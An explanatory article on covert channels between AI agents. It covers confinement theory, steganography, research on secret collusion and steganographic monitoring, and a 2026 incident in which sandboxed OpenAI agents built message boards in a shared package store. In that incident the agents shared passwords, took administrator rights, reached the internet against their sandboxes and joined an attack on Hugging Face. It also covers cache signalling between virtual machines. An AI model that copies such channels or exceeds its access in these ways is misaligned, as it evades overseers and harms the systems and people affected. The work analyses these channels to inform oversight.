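# Covert communication channels between AI systems: model weights, shared stores and hardware signals

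## Background: covert channels, hidden messages and how AI agents are run

A covert channel is a path for information that a system's rules do not allow, through something that nobody built to carry messages. Computer scientists have studied covert channels since the early 1970s, at first as a danger in computers shared by many users. They are now also a concern for AI agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools. An agent can write a file, start a program, read the result and continue from there. Companies run thousands of agents, often on unrelated tasks, and usually intend each one to work alone.

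Suppose two unrelated agents, A and B, each run in their own sandbox, an isolated computer environment where their actions take effect. Neither has internet access or a tool for sending messages. But both are allowed to install software from the same package server, a machine that stores programs and hands them out on request. How could anything A has reach B?

The simplest way is for A to leave something on the server that B can see, such as a file or the name of an empty folder. If the server accepts only software requests from A, those requests may still leave traces, such as a list of what the server recently fetched, and A can choose its requests to convey a message. Even without such a list, A can signal through the server's speed. When A floods the server with requests, B's downloads take longer, and B can measure the delay. B learns far less from a slow download than from a file,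 but this channel is much harder to prevent because the server has to spend time on the requests it answers.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, named the confinement problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The problem is how to run somebody else's program on private data so that it cannot leak that data. An example is a program that works out a person's taxes from their accounts. He thought designers already knew well enough how to stop such a program from reading files that the customer had not opened to it. The program could still do harm by calculating badly, though the customer would then have the wrong results as evidence. It could also pass the accounts to its owner, usually without leaving any sign.

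Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. The program can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner's program a message. It can also use a temporary file, if the owner checks often enough to read it before it disappears. Less obviously, the program can encode data in the customer's bill, because the owner receives a copy. Strict rules about the form of bills cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more work. Many systems forbid one program to write to a file while another is reading it, so a program with only read permission can signal by making a file busy or free, and another program can test which it is. Finally, the program can vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, and a second program running at the same time can detect the changes in the machine's speed.

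He sorted these into three kinds of channel:

- **Storage channels** run through anything the operating system keeps that the confined program can write and an outside program can read, at once or later. Files belong here, and so does the busy-or-free state of a file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program has every right to produce, such as the bill, with extra information loaded onto them.
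- **Covert channels**, in Lampson's narrow usage, are those "not intended for information transfer at all". His example is the program's effect on the load of the system.

Lampson considered total isolation, in which a confined program may call no other program, impractical. Even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information, and a program can do very little without such requests. He preferred a remedy he called masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer can work out the bill in advance from published prices, as firms do with purchase orders. The operating system then holds the program to a fixed pattern of use, slowing it down or adding pointless disk requests if necessary. Lampson conceded that this might be very inefficient. A customer willing to tolerate some leakage can limit the amount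 instead, which is less wasteful.

Someone has to list the channels before anyone can mask them, and Lampson saw that this limits masking. He thought the number of channels in an operating system was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and he doubted that there would ever be a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He argued that confinement is possible by assuming, openly and for the sake of argument, that his own examples were a complete list.

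A ceiling on leakage needs a unit. The capacity of a channel is how much information it can carry, in bits per second or bits per file, where one bit settles one even-odds yes-or-no question. Noise lowers capacity and rarely abolishes it. Lampson noted that information theory supplies a reliable encoding however small the program's effect on the system, provided the effect is not zero. A standard formula makes the point concrete. Let a sender make a machine either busy or quiet once a second, and let a receiver, with other programs interfering, misjudge the state with probability *p*, independently each time and equally often in both directions. Each signal then carries at most

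C = 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A receiver that guesses (*p* = 0.5) gets no information, while one that is right six times in ten (*p* = 0.4) gets about 0.03 bits a second. That rate is too slow to be useful for a long document, but a password of twenty characters, at eight bits each, would get through in about an hour and a half.

### Storage and timing

Later writers extended the term "covert" to include Lampson's storage channels, then divided covert channels by what the receiver observes. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, the Orange Book, made the division official. In a storage channel, one party changes something stored and another reads the change. In a timing channel, one party affects how long something takes and another measures it. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, define a timing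 channel as one that conveys information through when something happens rather than what happens.

"Something stored" covers more than files. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a document about an early operating system for many simultaneous users, gives as the classic case a resource, such as a table, that the whole system shares. One process fills the table, and another process, which has no right to read anything the first one holds, receives one bit of information by finding out whether the table is full. The operating system labels its files to control who may read them, but it doesn't label whether a table is full, because nobody thought of that as data.

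By this division, Lampson's busy file is a storage channel and his overloaded machine is a timing channel, though specialists still dispute whether every case fits cleanly into one category. Even so, the practical difference is large. A stored message can be read a week later, by its intended reader or by an overseer, meaning the person or program that checks what agents do and say. A timing signal disappears as soon as it occurs, so the sender and receiver must be running at the same time, and an overseer who kept no measurements cannot examine it later. The Orange Book required a search for storage channels at class B2, but for timing channels only at the stricter class B3.

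### The prisoners' problem

Research on hiding messages inside ordinary ones starts from a story that Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories published in 1984. Two accomplices are held in cells far apart. The warden lets them exchange letters, but his men carry the letters and he insists on being able to read every word. He allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners expect this, so they demand a way to check that a letter is genuine. They want to plan an escape, but writing in cipher would give them away, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless even to a reader with every reason to suspect them.

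The two could use a textbook code, agreed before their arrest, in which a sentence with an even number of words means 0 and one with an odd number means 1. "The soup was cold" would then mean 0, and "The soup was cold today" would mean 1.

The letter about soup is the cover, the ordinary-looking text that holds the message. It can hold one because including or omitting the word "today" hardly changes the open meaning, so the warden has no reason to care about it. The code also depends on prior agreement, since a reader who doesn't know the rule learns only about the soup. Its capacity is one bit per sentence, so twenty sentences carry twenty bits. That is enough to spell four letters of the alphabet, at five bits a letter, or to pick one plan out of a million that the two had numbered beforehand. How useful a small channel is therefore depends heavily on what the parties already share.

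Simmons hid his message in the proof that the letter was genuine. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* describes how this weakens the proof. Suppose a letter carries *m* bits of open text and *r* bits of authentication. The prisoners can use *l* of those *r* bits, with *l* smaller than *r*, for a hidden message without changing the open text, but the protection against forgery falls to *r* − *l* bits. With *r* = 20, a forger who guesses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts; if the prisoners use eight bits for the hidden message, he succeeds about once in four thousand. The warden, who looks only at the text, sees no difference. Simmons also showed that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that the hidden channel exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

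A warden can look for hidden messages or disrupt them. To look for them, he reads the letters and tests whether they differ statistically from what innocent prisoners write, which is called steganalysis. Specialists define a perfectly hidden message by comparing the probabilities of covers with and without one. To disrupt messages, he can add or drop a word here and there, which breaks the even-and-odd code even if he never suspected it. American postal censors did this in the Second World War when they moved the hands of watches in the post and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The reply suggests that the exact word had mattered. It also shows a weakness of the method, which is that correspondents may notice the interference.

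An overseer who reads what agents write to one another is in the warden's position, while an engineer who designs their sandboxes faces Lampson's problem and must also consider things that nobody would think to read.

### Related terms

Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence. Somebody on the same café network can tell that a customer's phone is exchanging data with a bank, but cannot read the data. Steganography hides the message's existence by putting it inside something that looks ordinary. For example, the first letters of the lines on a holiday postcard can spell out a name, while the postman sees only an ordinary postcard. People can combine the two methods by encrypting a text and then hiding the result.

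A side channel is an unintended leak of information. For example, a passer-by can tell that an office is busy from its lit windows at midnight. The same window becomes a covert channel if an employee whose contract forbids talking to the press raises or lowers the blind as a prearranged signal to a reporter across the street, because someone is now sending information deliberately, by agreement and against a rule. Engineers may judge a side channel harmless because it reveals nothing valuable, but two cooperating parties can still use it to communicate.

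A watermark is information placed in an object about the object itself, usually its origin, like the portrait that appears when someone holds a banknote up to the light. Its maker may disclose it publicly, but it has to survive attempts to remove it. Steganography uses some of the same techniques to keep a message from being noticed.

### How agents run, and what they share

A language model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. To use the model, a company loads the weights onto its machines and starts an instance, or running copy. Many instances can share the same weights, but each works from its own text, called its context. The context contains the instance's instructions, what it has written so far and what its tools have returned. Ordinary use does not change the weights, and the context is lost when a run ends unless it is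 saved. Developers therefore often give agents a memory, a file or database that later sessions can read.

A model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, passes the model's chosen actions to tools and returns the results. OpenAI's developer toolkit pairs a harness, which lets agents work across files and tools, with a sandbox that executes the work. The company also uses sandboxes in its own research, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing, but for a fraction of tasks it turns on features that let an agent delegate work to other agents and talk with them. The same model may therefore have a permitted channel to other agents in only some of its runs.

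An OpenAI technical report on the same incident, in which agents broke out of this isolation in July 2026, describes the earlier arrangement in more detail. Each run had its own container, a walled-off environment with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, and the company controlled the network boundary separately from the container. The settings varied with the task, and some tasks were to have no internet access. But agents that write software need software packages, and the boundary would have needed many openings if every container had fetched them from public sites. OpenAI had the containers use internal copies of those sites instead, including an instance of Artifactory, a package manager made by JFrog. Many workloads used the same Artifactory login.

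This was a sensible way to keep agents off the internet, but it also gave agents that were supposed to share nothing access to the same persistent store. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) points out that Artifactory does not isolate the activity of different users. An agent could notice which packages agents in other sandboxes were installing, even before any of them had tried to communicate. At that stage the package manager was a side channel. It became a covert storage channel once agents began leaving things there for others to find.

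The first medium for covert channels between AI systems is the shared store, meaning any lasting storage that more than one agent or session can read and change, such as a package server, a public website that accepts input, or a memory file. Shared stores lie at the edge of the sandbox, where an agent's permitted actions reach something outside. Agents may find one without looking for a way to communicate. According to OpenAI, unauthorised communication often began when one agent left itself a note in an external system and other agents came across it.

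Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, according to The Stack's coverage of OpenAI's systems. Linux hides other processes, files and networks from each container and limits how much processor time and memory it can use, but a successful attack on the kernel could expose the whole machine. OpenAI therefore used microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that each have their own kernel. This isolates programs better, but two microVMs may still run on the same physical processor. A processor has a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and what one program does can change how quickly another gets its data. Programs on Lampson's overloaded machine affect each other in the same way, on a larger scale.

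OpenAI tested this medium when it had its own models attack the boundaries of its training systems, an effort described in its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). In one experiment, agents in separate virtual machines on shared hardware exchanged test messages through the processor's cache, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026). The researchers had told the agents to exchange messages, and in most of the related tests they also specified the channel or supplied the code, so the result is evidence about whether agents can do this, but not much about whether they would do it unprompted.

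The weights are inside the agent and work differently from a store or a processor. Every instance reads them, but in ordinary use none can write to them, so A and B cannot use them to pass anything to each other while they work. Training changes the weights. A company may train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation, or train a model further on what its own instances did in earlier runs. Something in those outputs can then end up in the new weights, and so in every instance that loads them. This may take a long time, but it can reach a very large number of instances.

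Shared weights can also partly replace the prior agreement that the prisoners need. Two instances of one model have the same training, so they share the habits of naming and phrasing it produced, even if they have never communicated. An instance that has to guess where another would leave a note, or what it would call the file, can use its own choices as a good guide.

The weights are also a medium in a simpler sense. They make up a very large file, often of many billions of numbers, and small changes to some of those numbers have little effect on how the model behaves. Somebody who can edit the file can therefore make many choices like the prisoner's choice of whether to write "today", and use them to store data unrelated to the model.

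## What makes a channel between AI systems covert

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work alone used a package server to exchange messages. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called this a "secret message board", while Wijk and colleagues, who examined the agents' transcripts, called it "unsanctioned". A board is secret if the company doesn't know about it, and unsanctioned if the company never allowed it. Neither implies the other, since an employee can break a rule openly or keep a secret that no rule forbids.

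People who call a channel covert may have any of four questions in mind, and often run them together:

1. Is the exchange permitted? This depends on a rule about who may pass information to whom.
2. Is the medium meant for messages? An email system is, but a package store or a processor's cache is not.
3. Is the message's existence concealed from the overseer? Encryption alone does not do this.
4. Does a sender intend it? In a side channel, nobody does.

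Computer security specialists define covert channels by the first two questions, and steganography depends on the third. The fourth is harder to apply because it is unclear who has to intend what.

### Rules and media

Specialists have never settled on a single definition. The US government's *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* (1993) collects five. Lampson's depends on what the channel was meant for. Another traces covert channels to the variables in which a system records the state of its resources, and a third to how the system allocates those resources. A fourth, from Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), applies when programs communicate through things that people do not normally regard as data, such as whether a folder is empty. On systems that refuse to delete a folder with files in it, a program can check whether the folder is empty by trying to delete it.

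Under the fifth definition, a possible communication between two programs is covert if and only if the security policy forbids them to communicate. The Orange Book's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives a similar definition, which includes any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the policy.

If covertness depends on permission, the same channel can be covert under one policy and legitimate under another. The *Guideline* compares a policy that forbids all communication between two programs with one that lets information flow from the less sensitive program to the more sensitive one. A folder that both programs can reach may be a covert channel under the first policy and an authorised channel, in the permitted direction, under the second.

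The parties must also be unable to waive the policy. If users may share their files with whomever they like, a program acting for a user can give the files away by ordinary means, so the *Guideline* concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the program might also leak them covertly. Likewise, if a developer lets each agent decide what to tell the others, no channel between them breaks a rule.

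*Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, rejects the definition "any channel in violation of the security policy" as too broad to be useful. By that standard, an agent that broke a rule by sending another agent an ordinary email would be using a covert channel, even though the email log is the first place an engineer would look. The slides instead require that the channel use resources that nobody designed for communication between the parties.

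Shirey (2007) combines the two conditions in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*. He defines a covert channel as an unintended or unauthorised channel that lets two cooperating entities transfer information against the system's security policy, using a feature that the system's architects did not intend for that purpose. Each entity must also use only the access it is already allowed. For example, two employees who are forbidden to talk to each other but both have a key to the stationery cupboard can leave notes there without breaking in.

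NIST, the US standards agency, uses Shirey's main definition almost word for word in its glossary entry for *covert channel*. Neither NIST nor Shirey mentions concealment. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues software weaknesses, comes closer by adding that the system typically has not authorised the transfer and does not know of it. But "typically" means that the system's ignorance is usual, not required.

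Most discussions of covert channels are about leaked secrets, but the *Guideline* also covers channels that let untrusted users influence a program. In its example, a program that prints cheques should take instructions only from trusted staff. If an untrusted user can signal to it through a covert channel, the company may pay people it shouldn't. Agents have the same problem, because a message can change what the agent reading it does next. OpenAI says one cause of its incident was messages that led other agents away from their assigned goals.

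In its report, OpenAI calls communication between agents "not inherently problematic", though it can create risk. The company trains its most capable models to work together through an official collaboration tool, but objects when agents on independent tasks collaborate through channels they improvised. OpenAI believes the improvised channels began as a habit carried over from training with the official tool, where working together helped.

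Breaking a rule is also different from doing harm, so a company that only counts violations can miss a rise in serious cases. When OpenAI reviewed one training run, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, had risen sharply.

### Five invented cases

Two agents are translating a manual, and their company gives them a logged chat tool for dividing up the chapters. A clinic's agent sends a patient's record to a hospital's agent over an approved link, encrypted so that the overseer can see the message but not read it. An agent that is supposed to work alone leaves a file in a package cache with the question "Does anyone have the March sales figures?" Another agent, nearly out of time, writes "start again at row 400" for its next session. Two agents that schedule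 deliveries over an approved channel begin to call a missed delivery "a Tuesday" because the first one happened on a Tuesday.

| Case | Permitted? | Medium meant for messages? | Existence concealed? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official chat tool | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Openly encrypted record | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain note in a cache | No | No | No | Yes |
| Note for a later session | Depends on the rules | Depends on the place | No | Yes, for itself |
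| Shared jargon | Yes | Yes | No | They mean to talk, not to hide |

The note in the cache went through a covert channel under the security definition. None of the five cases is steganography, because an overseer who looked would find a message and recognize it as one.

The clinic's record is harmless only if the rules let agents keep its contents from the overseer. If the clinic requires its overseer to be able to read everything, the same message breaks a rule, even though it is just as visible and travels over the same link.

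Whether the note about row 400 uses a covert channel depends on where the agent puts it. Saving it in a memory file that the developer supplied is ordinary use. If the developer wanted each session to start afresh and the agent leaves the note in a shared temporary folder, it has used the same kind of channel as the agent looking for sales figures, with itself as both sender and receiver. Other agents may also read the note there.

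The delivery agents have broken no rule, and their overseer has every message. But he can't tell what "two Tuesdays in Leeds" means, so he may be no better off than if the agents had hidden the message from him. Hiding a message's meaning can damage oversight as much as hiding its existence, which is one reason researchers have looked for a definition that doesn't depend on how messages look.

### The message board that anyone could read

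Suppose that many agents leave plain notes for one another in a package store. The argument that they are using a covert channel goes as follows:

1. A channel is covert if it carries information between parties that the rules keep apart, through something not meant for messages, while each party stays within its access rights.
2. The rules keep these agents apart.
3. The store exists to supply software.
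4. The agents read and write the notes with access they already have.
5. Information passes between them.
6. Nothing in the first premise requires anyone to hide the notes.

It follows that the board is a covert channel, even if every note on it is in plain English.

The premises about the agents' situation held for the earliest board at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the agents built it with the shared login they already had for fetching packages, without exploiting any flaw. The fourth premise matters because an agent that breaks into a system to pass on a message has exceeded its access rights, and most engineers would call that an intrusion.

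The first premise is easier to dispute. In Lampson's terms, a note in a shared file uses a storage channel, not a covert one. Kemmerer's definition leads to a similar result. People regard a file as data, so a note in one travels by what he calls an overt channel, which the system's access rules are supposed to control. On this view, the problem is badly set permissions rather than a covert channel.

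This is partly a dispute about words, and usage has changed. NIST's definition of *covert storage channel* would include a plain note in a file. But the older distinction still helps in deciding what to do. An engineer can often stop a file from being used as a channel by changing who may write to it, but nobody can stop a machine from slowing down when it is busy. Lampson thought fairly straightforward techniques would prevent the misuse of storage once someone had identified all of it.

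A more natural objection is that "covert" ordinarily means hidden, and anyone could have read the board. The agents left their notes undisguised, in plain text, on the company's own server. Calling the board covert suggests a plot, even though the overseer only had to open the folder to read the notes.

A channel can be covert even when overseers are able to read it, because they look for messages where they expect them, and a package store holds many files that nobody has reason to open. OpenAI's responders had noticed one improvised board by late June 2026, but the company reports that in early July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents.

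The reply shows that a readable channel can escape oversight, but not that the channel was hidden. If being unread made a channel covert, it would stop being covert as soon as an engineer opened the right folder, even if the agents changed nothing. It is simpler to leave concealment out of the definition and ask about it separately. Concealment still matters a great deal in practice. Outside investigators could later go through tens of thousands of the agents' messages because the agents had not disguised them.

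### Secret collusion

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines secret collusion by two conditions, both of which are necessary. Agents collude when they coordinate in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended, at the expense of the system's objectives. The collusion is secret when they use steganography to communicate through hidden channels that look innocent. The readable message board is a case of collusion that isn't secret. If two agents hid birthday greetings in their reports, they would not be colluding, at least if the greetings did the system no harm.

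Their definition does not count encryption as covert if the monitor can decrypt it. It also excludes most of the channels Lampson described. In their basic model, agents talk over a known set of channels and the monitor can listen to all of them, like the warden who reads every letter. A signal sent through a processor's cache falls outside this model because the cache does not look like an innocent conversation. They recognise that access to outside tools could open further channels, and suggest restricting agents to trusted tools.

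Why would agents collude secretly? Motwani and colleagues divide an agent's objective into a main goal, *g*, and a condition on how it may reach that goal, *h*, and add the two. Suppose that two trading agents score 10 if they work separately and 14 if they collude, and that colluding in the open costs them a penalty of 6. Then:

- working separately scores 10;
- open collusion scores 14 − 6 = 8;
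- secret collusion, if nobody detects it, scores 14.

Secret collusion scores highest whenever collusion helps with the main goal and secrecy avoids the penalty. The paper also ranks honest work above open collusion, but this doesn't follow from those two assumptions unless the penalty also exceeds the gain from colluding. With a penalty of 3, open collusion would score 11 and beat honest work, which scores 10. The model also leaves out the chance that secret colluders get caught. If overseers catch them with probability *q*, their expected score is 14 − 6*q*, which is still better than 10 unless *q* is at least two-thirds. With these payoffs, a monitor that catches half of such cases would not deter them.

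### What a reader can do with a message

Classical steganalysis looks for hidden messages by comparing a suspect text with innocent ones. This is hard to do for the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, because collecting samples known to be innocent would already require a test for hidden messages. Strange wording is not a reliable sign of a hidden message either. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) reproduce some oddly worded reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model and note that it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoding.

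They propose looking at what readers can do with the text. A receiver, which may know a private code, and a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it, attempt the same task with and without the message. Each one's improvement measures how much usable information the message gives it. The steganographic gap is the difference:

gap = (receiver's score with the message − without it) − (sentinel's score with the message − without it).

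Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each answer half the questions correctly without the message, and with it the receiver gets 90% right and the sentinel 60%. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives 0.75, meaning the sentinel misses three-quarters of the benefit the receiver gets from the message. Subtracting the scores without the message helps avoid mistaking a more capable receiver for one that is reading hidden information. The correction is imperfect because a weak sentinel may gain more than the receiver from a message with nothing hidden in it, and Anwar and colleagues did find negative gaps of this kind.

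In one test, researchers trained models to track coin flips using private codewords. The gap was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1 when the sentinel had no such training, and it fell to 0.29 when the sentinel had learned some of the codewords.

Another test used information that was disguised but not private. A model summarised loan applications, then used its summaries to decide on them. In the biased data, English applicants always failed and Welsh ones always succeeded. The researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality and trained it to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants. It reached about 90% accuracy, whereas the honest rule, comparing income with expenses, would have given 70%. An overseer searching the summaries for the word "English" would have found nothing, but the gap was not positive, because an untrained copy of the base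 model could read the tone just as well.

The same text can have a gap for one task and not for another. The researchers scrambled the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the digits unchanged. The sentinel could still use the digits to get the answer, so the gap for that task was near zero. It could not easily tell whether the text contained remarks about being tested, and the gap for that task rose steeply. An overseer using this measure therefore has to decide beforehand what kind of hidden content would matter.

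The gap measures whether an overseer can use what agents tell one another, not whether they were allowed to say it, so it gives a different result from the security definition in more than one of the five cases. The note about sales figures has no gap, because a sentinel can read it as easily as any other agent, so the measure misses an unauthorised channel. The clinic's encrypted record would have a large gap if the sentinel lacked the key, although nobody disguised the record and the rules allowed it. The delivery agents' jargon would have a gap until the sentinel worked out what "a Tuesday" meant.

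Anwar and colleagues also state three conditions for using it. Someone must be able to intercept the message and replay it to different readers, which rules out a timing signal that nobody recorded. Someone must also be able to test the readers' responses without real consequences. Finally, the message must have its effect during the test, which would miss an instruction that becomes useful only a month later.

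### Whether anyone has to intend it

Someone who says that covert communication requires intent could mean an intent to inform, to break a rule, or to deceive the overseer. The agent that asked the cache for sales figures intended to communicate, because it wanted an answer. But it may not have known that a rule forbade this, and it did not try to hide the request.

Intent doesn't matter to an engineer examining a design. The Orange Book covers channels that a process *can* exploit, so a channel may exist for years before anything uses it. Intent matters when someone has to explain an actual exchange. Shirey's phrase "cooperating entities" implies that both sides participate, which distinguishes their exchange from a side channel.

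Cooperation can also begin after the first note is written. OpenAI's agents found notes that other agents had left for themselves, then started collaborating by leaving notes for each other in the same place.

Motwani and colleagues argue that secret collusion does not require an intent to deceive. In their scoring model, training that rewards results and punishes only the rule-breaking that graders can see favours behaviour that graders cannot see, whether or not the agent has anything like a plan. This seems right about how secret collusion could arise, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular odd message is an example of it.

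They argue that hidden messages are suspicious because such messages generally carry less information than open ones, so agents that already have a private, approved channel have little reason to hide anything except to avoid detection. This reasoning holds for a message hidden in a weather report, but not for jargon, which has an innocent explanation because it usually saves words. A fairer test for the delivery agents would be whether they talk about Tuesdays just as much when they believe no overseer is reading. If they do, convenience probably explains it.

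In the most extreme cases, the channel has no sender. For example, traits can pass from one model to another through training data even if nobody intended it.

### Whether copies count as separate parties

Two instances of one model run on the same weights. If they count as a single party, a note from one to the other is more like a diary entry than a message, and the phrase "two cooperating entities" may not describe them. Anwar and colleagues take a similar view when they treat a model's written reasoning as a message from the model to itself.

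Security rules have never depended on this kind of identity, though. They apply to running processes, and two processes may run the same program. Lampson went further and required a confined program to be memoryless, keeping nothing within itself from one call to the next. Suppose two rival firms use the same model in separate sessions. If one session leaves the other a note about its client's prices, that client is harmed as much as if the models had been different. So in deciding whether a channel is covert, the parties are whatever the security rules are meant to keep apart.

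How alike copies are still affects how easily they can coordinate. Motwani and colleagues asked instances of GPT-4, a model from 2023, to make the same choice as a copy without communicating. The instances often disagreed even though they had the same weights. They agreed on a random whole number about half the time, on a simple coding scheme about 56% of the time, and on a complex scheme only about 16% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the randomness with which models choose their words, and current models may do better.

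The agents in OpenAI's incident behaved partly like individuals and partly like a group. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that chose a name to distinguish itself from an earlier agent working on the same task. They also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the "collective". This loyalty is weak evidence that copies of a model are a single party, because agents built on two different models took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

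Similarity between models can also help the overseer. Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, then tested which sentinels could recover the hidden reasoning. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 did better than those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from one family may be similar enough to partly decode each other's output, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have interfered with the decoding.

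## A package store used as a message board

On 12 May 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs needed a protein database file that it could not get. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory, the store from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI lists this as the first post on what became a message board. The agent apparently doubted that the note would work. In reasoning that OpenAI published with its timeline, it considered leaving such a note and added "but likely no".

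Agents had written to the store before. OpenAI found a file from 20 April, and on 8 May an agent left another by accident while trying to reach online documents for a spreadsheet task. OpenAI counts neither file as a message.

The company had given a slightly different account at a security conference in early August. In that version, reported in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), testing of the model began on 7 May. Within a day the model got stuck on a cybersecurity evaluation. It then discovered that it could write to the store and left a note saying so. The later report also begins with an agent that could not finish its task, but it puts four days between the accidental file and the first note, and places both in training runs. Its dates are probably more accurate, because it came out about three weeks after the talk, when OpenAI had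 investigated further.

On 13 May, other agents exploring the store found such notes and began leaving their own, asking for information or files. By 26 May, agents were using what they read there to help them reach the internet, which their sandboxes were supposed to prevent. By late June, they were also sharing commands, results and passwords, and some had gained administrator rights over the store.

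On 4 July the agents' activity became so heavy that the store stopped working. Staff investigated the next day, found the unauthorised administrator access and took the store offline. A rebuilt store was running early on 6 July. It started empty, so the rebuild erased the message board, although nobody had set out to remove it.

### The board of 8 July

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. One of them, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone.

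One agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, worked for hours and concluded that nobody could solve the task in the intended way. By then it had noticed that it could create directories in the rebuilt store and that many other agents were using the store too, so it created a directory whose name was a request for ideas. Wijk and colleagues date this message to about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, while OpenAI's timeline lists the board's first entry at 16:01. The two times probably refer to different events, because the agent had discovered that it could make directories, and had made some as tests, about seven hours before it used one to send a message.

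About five hours before PHASEONE10841, other agents had started a smaller board elsewhere in the store. PHASEONE10841 didn't know about them, so agents came up with the idea at least twice within hours. This was not entirely a coincidence, because most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, and the training had probably reinforced the habit.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board. PHASEONE10841 had started the exchange but took the replies as a sign that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

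A directory name can hold only a short text, so agents sent a file by cutting it into pieces and creating a directory for each piece. Nearly 5,900 files took up more than a million names, an average of about 180 per file. The short names did little to restrict the agents, because the store put no practical limit on how many they could create. The length of the list was a bigger problem. When it reached 14 megabytes, some agents began to make separate directories as mailboxes so that they could check their own messages without reading everyone's.

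Anyone could also post under any name, so the agents, like Simmons's prisoners, needed a way to know that a message was genuine. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had impersonated another by mistake and set off an unintended action. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted the keys needed to check the signatures. A signature showed which key had signed a message, but not who held the key, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

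The agents' cooperation was uneven. One agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected. Another announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Wijk and colleagues think the board let agents do things none could have done alone, but say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

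### Why the store worked as a channel

Because the agents shared a login, any of them could read what another had written in the store.

Posts also stayed on the board after the agent that wrote them had stopped, which no timing channel could have offered. About ten hours after its first message, PHASEONE10841 heard from a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and passed on its notes through the board. Some sandboxes reset while an agent was working, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its posts in place, and one agent found messages it had written but could not remember sending.

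Agents could also see which packages others were fetching from the store. By July, an agent could therefore see that others were active before it wrote a note, whereas the agent that asked for the protein file in May had to guess that somebody might read its request.

The repair in early July was a rough test of which of these features mattered most. Staff removed the shared login from new workloads, but the board was back within three days. According to OpenAI, the agent that rebuilt it created directories with requests that needed no login. The shared login had made the first board easy to build, but a place where agents could leave lasting marks for one another was enough. The repair mainly aimed to restrict administrator rights, but preventing a third board would have required engineers to identify what one agent could change in the store that another could see.

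The agents' similarity may also have helped. They wrote in a dense shorthand, and others often seemed to understand messages that gave almost no context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. If so, their shared training partly took the place of a codebook.

### Was the board covert?

The July board, like the one before it, was a covert channel in the security sense, because the exchange was unauthorised and the store was not meant for messages. One of the agents that found the board called the store "a covert mailbox among agents".

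The July board also comes closer to meeting Kemmerer's stricter definition, which excludes notes in files. A directory's name is more like a label than data, and an engineer reviewing what agents were allowed to store in files could easily overlook the names they could give their directories.

The messages were largely readable, so their content was not well concealed. PHASEONE10841's first message ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that no other part of the program used the output of the flaw it had been given and that it wanted suggestions. Most of the files were in ordinary compressed formats. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified, and most of the rest were damaged or incomplete transfers.

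The rebuilt store still allowed directory names, which explains the move away from files more simply than an attempt to hide does. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. They add that their search could have missed clearer cases.

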